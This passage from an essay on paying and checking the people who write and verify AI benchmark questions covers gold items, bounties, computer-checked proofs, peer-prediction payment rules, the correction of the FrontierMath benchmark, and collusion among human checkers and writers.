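Most MMLU questions are easy for current models, so the models' agreement on an answer is good evidence that it is correct. Their agreement is weaker evidence when a writer designed the item to mislead them, because a good trap will often lead several models to the same wrong answer. Agreement among models is a good reason to send an item to an expert, who should still solve it without seeing the key or the models' answer.

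### Gold items

An honest blind check can take hours, and a checker who skips it may still produce a plausible answer. The laboratory can detect this by mixing gold items, whose answers it already knows, into the checker's ordinary work.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies gold items with a principal-agent model, the standard economic model of moral hazard. The annotators choose the better of two chatbot responses. In one version of the model, an annotator considers each pair properly with probability θ and otherwise chooses at random. The company sees only the answers to n gold items. It estimates θ as the value that makes those answers most likely, and pays a bonus on top of the base salary if the estimate passes a test.

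The annotator knows this and chooses θ to maximise the expected value of

G(w) − E(θ),

where w is total pay, G(w) is what that pay is worth to the annotator, and E(θ) is the cost of the effort.

When the answers to the gold items are beyond doubt, an annotator gets a share (1 + θ)/2 of them right on average, so the estimate of θ is twice the share of correct answers, minus 1. Someone with 34 correct answers out of 40 has an estimated θ of 0.7. If 34 is the pass mark, the chance of a bonus depends on effort as follows:

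| Share of pairs considered properly | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 70% | 61% |

An annotator who guesses on one pair in ten is still almost as likely to get the bonus. The company can raise the pass mark, but then it will sometimes refuse the bonus to careful annotators who make an occasional mistake.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with the best contract, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 100 gold items to 400 cuts it by a little more than half. The variance falls this slowly because annotators respond to a more accurate test by reducing their effort until they are close to the pass mark, where luck still affects the result. If their effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would shrink exponentially as the company added gold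 items. The remaining variance raises the risk premium that the company has to pay. For an annotator who didn't mind risk, the company would need only one gold item, provided enough money depended on it.

The model implies that a good gold item must have a highly certain answer, because a wrong answer to a debatable question doesn't show whether the annotator was careless or had a different opinion. The item must also have the same format as the others and come from the same kind of material, so that annotators treat it the same way. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred, because annotators can exploit a small set more easily.

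They choose gold items with a reward model, an AI model that predicts which response people will prefer, and take the pairs with the highest-confidence predictions. On most of the six datasets they tried, the predictions for the top tenth of pairs by confidence matched the human labels more than 90% of the time. Some gold items could still be wrong, so they suggest that experts screen the selection.

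Liu and colleagues then tested these items on 90 annotators from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. They compared the items with a common kind of attention check that contains an explicit instruction, such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they measured the gap in accuracy on the ordinary questions between annotators who got every gold item right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the disguised gold items, which suggests that they are better at identifying careful annotators. The experiment doesn't show that the prospect of a bonus made anyone more careful.

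Gold items for hard exam questions need to be selected differently. The items that a model is most certain about are usually easy, and a checker could get them right by asking a chatbot. A laboratory can instead use difficult items that several experts have independently solved. When checkers are shown the answer key, it can plant a wrong key based on a mistake that writers really make, such as forgetting a case. Some gold items must have correct keys, or a checker could pass by rejecting everything.

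Testing each checker on many gold items is also expensive and slow. At $200 a check, 40 gold items would cost $8,000 per checker. Someone who does 20 checks a week, a tenth of them gold, would need 20 weeks to finish them. Most laboratories will have to judge their expert checkers on far fewer, so one wrong answer is a reason to look at the person's other work before drawing conclusions.

### Making it unprofitable to skip a check

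How large does the penalty for skipping have to be? Let s be the amount that a checker saves by skipping a check, g the share of items that are gold, d the chance that a gold item exposes the skipping, and L the loss to the checker when it does. Skipping doesn't pay if

g × d × L ≥ s.

If skipping saves $20 worth of time, 10% of items are gold and a gold item exposes skipping 80% of the time, the loss must be at least $20 / (0.1 × 0.8) = $250. The required loss changes quickly with the other figures:

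| Saved by skipping | Share of gold items | Required loss |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | $125 |
| $20 | 10% | $250 |
| $20 | 5% | $500 |
| $200 | 10% | $2,500 |

Few contractors would agree to a $2,500 fine, so the usual penalty is the loss of future work. Suppose an honest checker earns $15 more per check than they could elsewhere. Losing the job then costs them $250 only if they expect to do at least 17 more checks, so the threat weakens as a project nears its end. The laboratory could instead pay $250 for every gold item answered correctly. This would raise average pay per check by $25 for an honest checker and by $5 for one who skips the work, giving the required $20 difference.

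These figures assume that honest checkers always pass. If they fail a fraction f of gold items, the condition becomes g × (d − f) × L ≥ s. The required loss rises to $286 if f is 10%, and to $500 if the gold items are so hard that f is 40%. In the second case, honest checkers would lose an average of $20 per check in penalties, as much as they could save by skipping, and sensible people would leave. Gold items should be hard enough to require real work but well within the ability of a qualified checker.

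Auditing ordinary items is a much weaker deterrent. If 10% of keys are wrong, an audit will miss most skipped checks because the key was right anyway. With a 10% audit rate and auditors who catch 80% of wrong keys, the loss needed to deter skipping is $20 / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8) = $2,500. Audits are more useful for estimating how many errors remain, although that takes a large sample. If an auditor solves 50 accepted items and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 6%.

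### How FrontierMath went from 7% to 42%

The correction of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark shows how far off an estimate can be when nobody has checked every problem. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the 350 problems in the original version.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that the institute estimated an error rate of 7% when it released FrontierMath. Errors included fatal ambiguities in the question and faults in the answer key or grading program. By October 2025 the institute knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it used 10% as a cautious figure.

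On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review.

It released the second version on 12 June:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
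| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 (42%) of the 350 problems. The error rate was slightly lower in the hardest tier, at 38%, than in the rest. But Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in that tier and only 5 of the 128 elsewhere, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

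The final figure was six times the original estimate and 21 times the 2% known in October. The October figure included only errors that people had already noticed, which is a poor guide to the total when problems take so long to check. By the time of the final figure, models had become good enough reviewers to make it practical to check every problem with AI assistance.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Every model scored higher on the corrected version, but the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The faulty problems had apparently lowered every model's score without favouring any model much. The original scores were therefore still useful for ranking the models, but badly misleading about how much mathematics they could do.

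Using the faulty scores, Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once. It estimated that the models available then would solve fewer than 70% even with unlimited attempts. Assuming that 10% of the problems contained errors, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for those models.

The later review found no error in 57% of the problems in those tiers, the same share that models had solved. This is probably partly a coincidence, since some of the unsolved problems must have been sound and models may have matched the answer keys of some faulty ones. Still, many of the problems that seemed too hard for models must have been faulty. Epoch AI had also given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had ever solved, and it solved none of them. Some of those ten may have been faulty.

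### Paying outsiders to report errors

A laboratory can also offer a bounty to anyone who finds a mistake. Scale AI and CAIS did this for Humanity's Last Exam, in a programme that ended on 21 March 2025. They paid only for major errors, and only the first person to report each one. They required reports to go through a private form and disqualified anyone who posted a question or error publicly. The organisers decided which reports deserved a reward and how much to pay, with no guaranteed minimum.

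Suppose a question takes two hours to check, the reviewer could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, 20% of questions contain a major error, and a valid report has a 50% chance of being both first and rewarded. To cover the reviewer's time, the bounty has to be at least $100 / (0.2 × 0.5) = $1,000. If the reward is smaller or uncertain, sensible people will look only for errors they can spot in a few minutes. The audits after the bounty still found many disputed answers, which suggests that many errors took longer than that to find.

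A better bounty would publish its rates in advance and pay more for errors in questions that take longer to check. It could also let people reserve a question for a few days, so that nobody spends hours checking it and then finds that someone else has already reported the error. The organisers excluded their own employees and contractors. A laboratory would also have to exclude the question's writer and the writer's associates, who could otherwise plant an error and get paid for finding it.

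Bounties suit public benchmarks best, because people can't find errors in questions they haven't seen. A laboratory with private items could make the same offer to a small group of experts under a confidentiality agreement.

### Items that a computer can check

For some items, a computer can check the answer without an answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step. A separate program checks that the model proved the exact statement it was given, didn't redefine its terms, and didn't add the conclusion as an assumption.

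The test is also very hard. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five.

Lean removes the need for an answer key, but someone still has to check that each formal statement matches the conjecture the mathematician had in mind. If it doesn't, a model can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Fifty of the statements came from an existing public library. AI drafted another 18, and Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, reviewed each of them. A model can also succeed by disproving a statement, so an error that makes a statement false may be noticed when a model disproves it too easily, but an error that leaves it true and difficult could go unnoticed for a long time.

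A model can also find a correct argument but fail because it can't express the argument in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's standard library. A low score on such a test may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability.

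Some problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a solution to an equation, so an ordinary program can verify the answer. Epoch AI's other set of unsolved problems works this way, and the fee usually depends on the checking program. Epoch AI tests each program on variants of the problem with known solutions, according to its *About FrontierMath*. Even so, Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". Epoch AI also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, since a program can check an object but can't confirm that none exists.

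The format also affects which subjects a laboratory tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that its collection favours combinatorics and number theory, and leaves out many important questions because a program can't check their answers. The same restriction would exclude most of the law, medicine and history questions that laboratories buy from contractors.

A verified proof may also be clumsy, unoriginal or unreadable. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as an alternative, asks models for proofs in ordinary language and has mathematicians judge them. In its second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who or what had written them. They considered novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness. Such review covers much more of what mathematicians value, but the verdicts are subjective, and the organisers need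 referees again for every new model.

A laboratory that buys computer-checked items can save most of the cost of blind solving. It should spend some of the savings on a second expert, who writes a formal statement from the plain-language question without seeing the existing one, and then compare the two statements. For items with a checking program, the second expert can write one solution that should pass and several plausible but wrong ones that should fail.

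## Paying checkers when the right answer is unknown

Gold items, audits and checking programs all rely on an answer that somebody already trusts. For most hard items, the laboratory has only the writer's key and its checkers' opinions of it. It can still reward careful checking by comparing the checkers' reports. But two checkers can agree because they made the same mistake, or because neither did any work.

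Suppose each checker gets a batch of items and reports each one as sound or unsound. In fact, 80% are sound. A checker who puts $10 worth of effort into an item judges it correctly 85% of the time, whether it is sound or not. A checker who makes no effort can report "sound" every time.

### Output agreement

The simplest rule is *output agreement*, which pays two people when their answers to the same question match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in the ESP game (2004), in which two players see the same picture, type words that describe it, and score when they type the same word. A player who recognises a rare breed of dog will usually do better to type "dog", because the other player is more likely to type that than the name of the breed.

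Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, found that the rule draws out common knowledge instead of the truth. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Two chemists might each have read the paper that refutes an answer key. Unless each expects the other to have read it too, both will earn more by reporting that the key is right.

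Two careful checkers in the example match on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of items. Two checkers who always say "sound" match on all of them. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which everyone gives the same report whatever the item and nobody can gain by being the only one to switch to honest work.

Output agreement gives a checker little incentive to be careful, even when everyone else is. A careful checker says "sound" on 71% of items (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15), so a lazy colleague who always says "sound" will match 71% of the time. Checking carefully raises the chance of a match by only 3.5 percentage points, so the laboratory would have to pay about $286 a match to justify $10 worth of effort.

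A checker who has done the work can also earn less by reporting honestly. If 90% of items are sound, a careful checker who finds a flaw should expect a careful colleague to say "sound" 58% of the time, because the flaw is fairly likely to be a false alarm. The checker would then earn more by not reporting the flaw.

Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show how a group can come to agree on uninformative reports without anyone planning it. In their example, people see a degree of quality but must report "high" or "low". The average quality is 0 and the official pass mark is 0.1. Someone who sees 0.11 should report "high", but expects a colleague to be above the mark only 48% of the time, and so reports "low". Once people near the mark do this, the effective mark rises, and the people just above the new mark have the same reason to switch.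 Eventually everyone reports "low" whatever they see. If the pass mark is below the average, everyone ends up reporting "high" instead, so a laboratory whose items are mostly acceptable is more likely to end up with checkers who approve everything.

### Treating a report as a forecast

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way round this in 2005 and called it *peer prediction*. The buyer treats each checker's report as a forecast of what another checker will say, and scores the forecast. If checker i reports rᵢ and checker j reports rⱼ, then i earns

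R(P(· | rᵢ), rⱼ),

where P(· | rᵢ) is the probability of each possible report from j, given i's report, and R is a proper scoring rule such as one minus the Brier score.

In the example, a checker who finds an item unsound should expect a careful colleague to agree 56% of the time. The buyer therefore forecasts a 56% chance that the colleague will say "unsound" if the checker reports "unsound", and an 18% chance if the checker reports "sound". A checker who has found a flaw can expect a score of 0.75 for reporting it and 0.61 for hiding it. The method works even when most colleagues will say "sound", because the checker no longer has to guess the most popular answer.

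The rule makes three demanding assumptions. The first is that the buyer knows the probabilities in advance, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider extremely unrealistic in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. The second is that the checkers share the same view of those probabilities. The third is that they have already formed an opinion, as diners have after a meal, but a checker who hasn't yet opened the item still has to decide whether to do the work.

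The scheme also still has equilibria in which reports carry no information about the items. If every checker reports "sound" for every item, the buyer enters a forecast of 82% for "sound", "sound" comes up every time, and each checker scores 0.97, whereas honest, careful checkers average only 0.82.

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) removes the need for the buyer to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k then scores

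log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σₘ x̄ₘ log(yₘ / x̄ₘ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, yₘ is this person's prediction for answer m, and α is a positive weight. The first term is high for answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose everyone predicts that 15% will say "unsound", and 30% do. The first term gives log 2, or 0.69, to checkers who said "unsound" and log(0.70/0.85), or −0.19, to those who said "sound", so a minority can score higher than the majority. The term favours honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do.

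Prelec's guarantee assumes that people start from the same beliefs and that the group is very large (infinite, in the proof), but a laboratory usually has two or three checkers for each item. In 2012, Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a version for small groups. It moves a second checker's prediction up or down according to the first checker's verdict, then scores the adjusted prediction against a third checker's verdict. If the second checker predicts a 70% chance of "sound", a first verdict of "sound" moves this to 100% and a verdict of "unsound" moves it to 40%. The drawback is that checkers earn the maximum if they all give the same report regardless of the item and predict it with certainty.

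Both versions require checkers to report probabilities. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues expect simpler rules to be more popular in practice, partly because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the fact that checkers usually judge many items. Two people who always say "sound" agree on the same item, but they agree just as often when one is looking at item 12 and the other at item 40. Careful checkers agree more often when they are looking at the same item. The score is the difference:

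score = A − B.

A is 1 if the two checkers agree on a shared item and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the first checker's report on a second item matches the other checker's report on a third, and 0 otherwise. The buyer can also calculate B from many other items as B = fg + (1 − f)(1 − g), where f is the share of those items that the first checker called sound and g is the share that the other checker called sound.

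| What the two checkers do | Agree on the same item | Agree on different items | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully | 74.5% | 58.8% | 0.157 |
| Both always say "sound" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is careful, the other always says "sound" | 71% | 71% | 0 |

The 58.8% is 0.71² + 0.29², the chance that two people who each say "sound" 71% of the time will agree by accident. Always saying "sound" would earn the maximum under output agreement, but here it earns nothing. If checking an item carefully takes $10 worth of effort, each point of the score must be worth $10 / 0.157, or about $64, for a careful checker's average pay to just cover that effort.

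More generally, if a share s of the items is sound and careful checkers are right with probability p, the mean score is 2s(1 − s)(2p − 1)². The value that each point must have to cover $10 of effort changes a good deal with both:

| Items that are sound | Checkers right 95% of the time | Right 85% | Right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $39 | $64 | $195 |
| 90% | $69 | $113 | $347 |
| 95% | $130 | $215 | $658 |

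The payment rule costs more to run when the writers are better. Fewer of their items are flawed, so careful checkers less often reach a different verdict from lazy ones who answer "sound" without checking, and the score has to be scaled up to magnify this smaller difference.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays checkers more. They assume only two possible verdicts, items that are independent and look alike beforehand, careful verdicts that are more accurate than a coin toss, and checkers who don't know who their partners are. Everyone saying "sound" is still an equilibrium, because a lone careful checker would spend $10 and earn nothing on average. But it pays less than honest work if each point is worth more than $64.

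### More than two verdicts

A laboratory may want more detail than "sound" or "unsound", so it might let checkers label an item "sound", "ambiguous" or "wrong key". People often disagree about which of the last two labels applies, and the rule above treats that like any other disagreement.

Shnayder and colleagues handle this with a table they call the delta matrix. For each pair of verdicts i and j,

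Δᵢⱼ = P(first says i and second says j) − P(first says i) × P(second says j).

An entry is positive when the two verdicts appear together on the same item more often than they would by chance. Here is an invented example:

| | Sound | Ambiguous | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | 0.18 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| **Ambiguous** | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| **Wrong key** | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

If only identical verdicts count as agreement, honest checkers average 0.30, the sum of the diagonal. They can raise this to 0.36 by saying "wrong key" whenever they think an item is ambiguous, which adds the two entries of 0.03. The laboratory then can't tell which items they thought were ambiguous and which they thought had wrong keys.

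The *correlated agreement* rule counts a pair of verdicts as agreement whenever its entry in the matrix is positive. As before, the buyer subtracts the agreement on different items:

score = S(rᵢ, rⱼ on the shared item) − S(rᵢ on a second item, rⱼ on a third),

where S is 1 for a pair with a positive entry and 0 for any other. Honest checkers now average 0.36, and merging the two verdicts gains them nothing. An empty report still averages 0, because every row and column of the matrix adds up to 0.

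However, checkers also lose nothing by merging "ambiguous" and "wrong key", because the two verdicts have the same pattern of positive entries and the rule can't tell them apart. Shnayder and colleagues guarantee only that no strategy pays more than honesty and that any strategy that ignores the items pays less than honesty, which they call *informed truthfulness*. They also prove that, for some patterns of opinion, no scoring table used in this way can make honesty strictly the best choice.

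The problem is common in real grading. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other's work on 104 questions. The simpler rule requires that one grader's verdict make every different verdict from another grader less likely. This held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five. On the questions with four or five, a grade of 2 from one student made a 3 from another more likely.

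Correlated agreement requires the buyer to know which entries are positive. A buyer who doesn't know can estimate this from the reports, but only with many items. The number needed for Shnayder and colleagues' guarantee grows with the cube of the number of verdicts, so going from two verdicts to four multiplies it by about eight. Letting checkers grade items from 1 to 10 could therefore be expensive.

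### When the expert is outnumbered

These rules pay checkers partly for their partners' ability. If the two checkers are right with probabilities p and q, the mean score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is 2s(1 − s)(2p − 1)(2q − 1). An expert who is right 95% of the time averages 0.20 with a partner who is right 85% of the time, but only 0.06 with one who is right 60% of the time. At $64 a point, the expert earns about $13 an item with the first partner and less than $4 with the second for the same work, and the lower amount doesn't cover the $10 cost of checking carefully. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof allows for unequal ability, but the buyer has to set the rate high enough for the worst pairing or match specialists with each other.

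Items with errors that most checkers miss cause a worse problem. Suppose an expert finds a subtle error in an answer key and knows that colleagues will miss it. The colleagues call 29% of all items unsound, but they will call this one unsound only 15% of the time, the same rate as for a sound item. Reporting the error has an expected score of 0.15 − 0.29 = −0.14, and calling the item sound has an expected score of +0.14. At $64 a point, the expert can expect to earn about $18 less by reporting the error.

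The proofs don't rule this out, because they assume that the expert knows only "sound" or "unsound" and has no idea how obvious the flaw is, though real experts usually do. Prelec's rule can reward a minority, but only when more people notice the flaw than the group predicted, so it won't help an expert who is the only one to notice it. A laboratory that uses any of these rules should pay separately for objections that a later review upholds.

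Frongillo and colleagues found a related limit on where the buyer can set the pass mark. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, checkers need not slide into approving or rejecting everything, but in many cases only one pass mark is stable, and it depends on how opinions are distributed. If the buyer announces a stricter standard for what counts as ambiguous, checkers may still do best by drifting back to the old one. Frongillo and colleagues suggest using correlated agreement to ask for three grades, which the buyer then converts to a yes or no. In their model, this gives the buyer more pass marks to choose from.

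### Noisy and negative pay

A checker's pay for a single item is mostly luck. With one comparison item from each checker and $64 a point, a careful checker gains $64 on 31% of items, gets nothing on 54%, and loses $64 on 15%. The average is $10 an item, with a standard deviation of about $42. After 25 items, a careful checker still has roughly a one in ten chance of owing money.

Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that adding 1 to every score keeps payments from going below zero. But in the example this adds $64 an item, so the laboratory pays an average of $74 for $10 worth of care. A lazy checker with careful colleagues collects $64.

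Cut-offs cause the same problem here as with forecasts, because these rules make honesty the best strategy only on average. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two checkers and two items, where each item serves once as the shared item and once as the comparison. A checker who gives the same verdict on both items always scores 0. With the accuracy assumed here, an honest checker gets the lowest possible score, −1, about 3% of the time. A vendor that dismissed everyone who scored −1 would therefore dismiss some honest checkers but never a checker who always says "sound".

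Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules under which honest reporting is *stochastically dominant*, meaning that an honest checker is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given cut-off. The lotteries that work for forecasts achieve this, but they make pay even noisier. For two verdicts they propose a neater solution, *enforced agreement*. The buyer decides beforehand how many "sound" reports to count, say 71 out of 100. If a checker says "sound" 100 times, a program picks 29 at random and changes them to "unsound". The buyer then pays for simple matches.

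With careful colleagues, the lazy checker now matches on about 59% of items, while an honest checker, whose reports need only a few changes, matches on about 73%. The proof assumes only that each verdict makes the same verdict from a colleague more likely, and it holds for any target number. It doesn't generally extend to three or more verdicts, or to prizes for the highest-ranked checkers.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 checkers judging 50 items each, using data from real yes-or-no judgements about chemical compounds. Enforced agreement with a cut-off bonus cost less for a given level of effort than any rule they tested that made pay proportional to the score. However, the simulated checkers chose the effort that maximised their earnings, and real checkers may be less good at working this out.

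### How many items must two checkers share?

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule assumes that careful checkers are better than chance, so it can work with one shared item and one further item from each checker. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) ask what a buyer can do without any such assumption. They study rules whose average payment measures how much one checker's reports reveal about the other's. The measure must be zero when the reports are unrelated, and no checker can raise it by distorting what they saw.

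No useful rule of this kind exists for a fixed number of shared items below four. With four or five shared items and two verdicts, there is exactly one, apart from changes of scale. It uses determinant mutual information, a measure that the computer scientist Yuqing Kong introduced. For four items, Aznag and colleagues reduce the best version to a short table:

| Pattern of the four pairs of reports | Score |
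|---|---|
| Two items where both say "sound" and two where both say "unsound" | 8/3 |
| Two items where only the first checker says "sound" and two where only the second does | 8/3 |
| Each of the four possible combinations once | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The second row rewards perfect disagreement because a buyer who makes no assumptions can't rule out that one checker has reversed the labels.

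In the running example, careful checkers score an average of 0.098 under this rule, so covering $40 of effort on four items would mean paying about $407 a point. A checker would then receive about $1,085 in 5.5% of batches, lose about $542 in 3.7%, and get nothing in the other 91%. Few people would accept that contract. More shared items make the score less variable, and Aznag and colleagues give the formula with the least variance for any number of shared items from four upwards.

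If the number of items isn't fixed, a payment rule can work with an average of three. One version keeps sending items until the first checker repeats an earlier report, and pays more the longer this takes. Aznag and colleagues note that a checker can therefore raise the payment by refusing to repeat a report. A laboratory would do better to give each pair of checkers a few dozen shared items and pay them at the end.

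### Why writers are harder to pay this way

All these rules need at least two people to report on the same thing. A laboratory can arrange this for checkers by sending one item to several of them. But each writer's item is unique, as the laboratory wants, so comparing it with another writer's item would show only that the two are different.

A joint bonus uses output agreement between the writer and an expert, because the laboratory pays the writer when the expert's blind answer matches the key. This gives the writer a reason to choose questions whose answers other experts will already know. The model-failure test rejects most of these familiar questions, but an original question with a correct and surprising answer is still risky for the writer.

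Blind solving also makes it harder for checkers to agree without doing the work. A checker asked for the value of an integral has no obvious lazy answer to give, as they would if asked whether the item is sound, and two people who guess will rarely match. Simple output agreement may therefore work tolerably well for blind answers, as long as the checkers don't all take them from the same chatbot.

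Written reviews are a harder case, since two good reviews of an item will hardly ever use the same words. A laboratory could extend peer prediction to them by having a language model estimate how much one review helps to predict another. If a and b are two checkers' reviews of the same item, the first checker would score

log P(b | item, a) − log P(b | item).

If both checkers noticed that a proof fails when n = 2, the first review makes the second much easier for the model to predict, so the score is high. Subtracting the second term removes credit for anything the model could have predicted from the item alone, such as the mention of a proof.

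This method could reward checkers for specific criticism, which paying for a "sound" or "unsound" verdict can't do. But two checkers who paste in the same stock phrases will score well, because their reviews predict each other, unless the laboratory subtracts how well their reviews of different items predict each other. An expert who is the only one to notice a flaw gets no credit for it. The method would also pay writers only for reviewing each other's items, so the items themselves would need some other test.

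### Peer comparison or spot checks?

Checkers can also coordinate on answers that vary from item to item. Suppose they all say "sound" when an item's reference number is even and "unsound" when it is odd. They agree on every shared item and on half of the others, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them a mean score of 0.5, compared with 0.157 for honest work. At $64 a point, they earn $32 an item for no effort, while a checker who reads the item earns $10, which only covers the $10 cost of reading it.

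Gao and colleagues show that this weakness is general. They consider rules that work without advance knowledge of the probabilities and with any group of three or more checkers. For every such rule, there are situations in which all the checkers would be better off reporting an irrelevant feature that they can all see with little effort, such as an essay's length or formatting. The rule cannot distinguish that feature from the one the buyer cares about. Experiments on whether people coordinate like this have given mixed results.

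The alternative is to compare some reports with a trusted expert's and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Gao and colleagues score the compared reports much as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, with the expert in place of the second checker. As with gold items, care is worthwhile for the checker when the extra pay it earns on a compared item, multiplied by the share of items compared, is at least the cost of taking care.

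With an expert who is always right, careful work scores 0.224 and lazy work scores 0. If the laboratory checks 10% of items, each point must be worth $10 / (0.1 × 0.224), or about $446. Paying only for matches with the expert would be much less efficient. Each match would have to be worth $2,000, because a careful checker matches on 85% of items and one who always says "sound" matches on 80%.

Gao and colleagues prove that combining spot checks on some items with peer comparison on the others takes at least as many spot checks as using spot checks alone, for every peer-comparison rule of this general kind that they know of. If each point is worth $500, spot checks alone make care worthwhile when they cover 9% of items. If the laboratory pays for unchecked items by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule at the same rate, it has to check 64% before honest work pays everyone better than the reference-number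 trick. Peer comparison rewards the trick on every unchecked item, and the spot checks have to outweigh that reward. If pay for unchecked items is constant, each checker's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, call random checks very wasteful at the scale needed, although they leave out the formal argument. They also prove that if each item has even a small chance of having a trusted person among its checkers, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium. Mixing trusted people in with the other checkers would then be very cheap. But their model only lets checkers report their honest judgement or a guess, so it leaves out the reference numbers.

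Gao and colleagues' comparison counts only the number of spot checks and leaves out what the checkers are paid. They had student graders in mind, who are rewarded with marks that cost the university nothing, but a laboratory pays in dollars. Adding a point to each checked score to avoid negative pay would bring the average payment to about $55 an item with 10% spot checks. If the expert charges $200, the checks add another $20 an item. The total of $75 is almost the same as the $74 for peer comparison, which also needs a second checker on each shared item. Spot checks would compare better if the expert charged less or the checkers were less accurate.

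The expert's verdict can be imperfect, but it must be independent of the mistakes that the laboratory wants to catch. If the expert tends to miss the same flaws as everyone else, spot checks will penalise the one checker who finds them. On the hardest items, the laboratory may need two experts for each spot check, which doubles the price.

For most laboratories, it makes sense to base pay on spot checks and use peer comparison to decide where to make more of them. Gao and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the chance of a spot check depend on the checkers' reports. A pair of checkers who average close to 0 over 100 shared items may be marking every item "sound". A very high score is also suspicious. When 80% of items are sound, two perfect checkers would average only 0.32, so a pair averaging 0.5 is probably agreeing on something other than whether the items are sound.

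## Preventing collusion between writers, checkers and vendors

Two checkers who agree unusually often may be colluding, may be one person with two accounts, or may be honest people who trained in the same department. The laboratory has to tell these cases apart, because most of its checks work only if people judge items without knowing each other's answers.

Writers can have a strong incentive to collude with checkers. In the earlier example with a $600 joint bonus, a careless item earned the writer $57 on average. If a friend among the checkers approved everything, the average would rise to $570, and the two could share the extra $513.

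| Who coordinates | What they gain | What the laboratory may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers who settle on one answer | Pay for checks they didn't do | Agreement far above that of other pairs, and the same mistakes on gold items |
| Writers and checkers who approve each other's work | Bonuses for weak items | One checker passes a writer's items much more often than other checkers do |
| One person with several accounts | More submissions than the cap allows, or approval of their own items | Shared devices, payment details or working hours |
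| Writers who share a template | A full fee for each copy of one idea | Items with the same structure from apparently unconnected people |
| A vendor and the checkers it employs | A fee for every item delivered | A pass rate that the laboratory's own audits don't support |

Writers can use false accounts to get around the weekly cap on submissions. In the same example, a careful writer under the cap earned a surplus of $330 for a 30-hour week, and a careless writer earned $85 for five hours. With four accounts, the careless writer would earn a surplus of $340 for 20 hours.

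Shared templates are harder to judge. Writers do nothing wrong by swapping advice about what fools a model, and the linguists who entered the Dynabench competition recommended it. But the laboratory loses money when twenty people fill in the same template and each collects the fee for an original idea. Even then, the writers may not have colluded, since people who use the same AI model can end up with very similar items.

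### Copying to avoid the work

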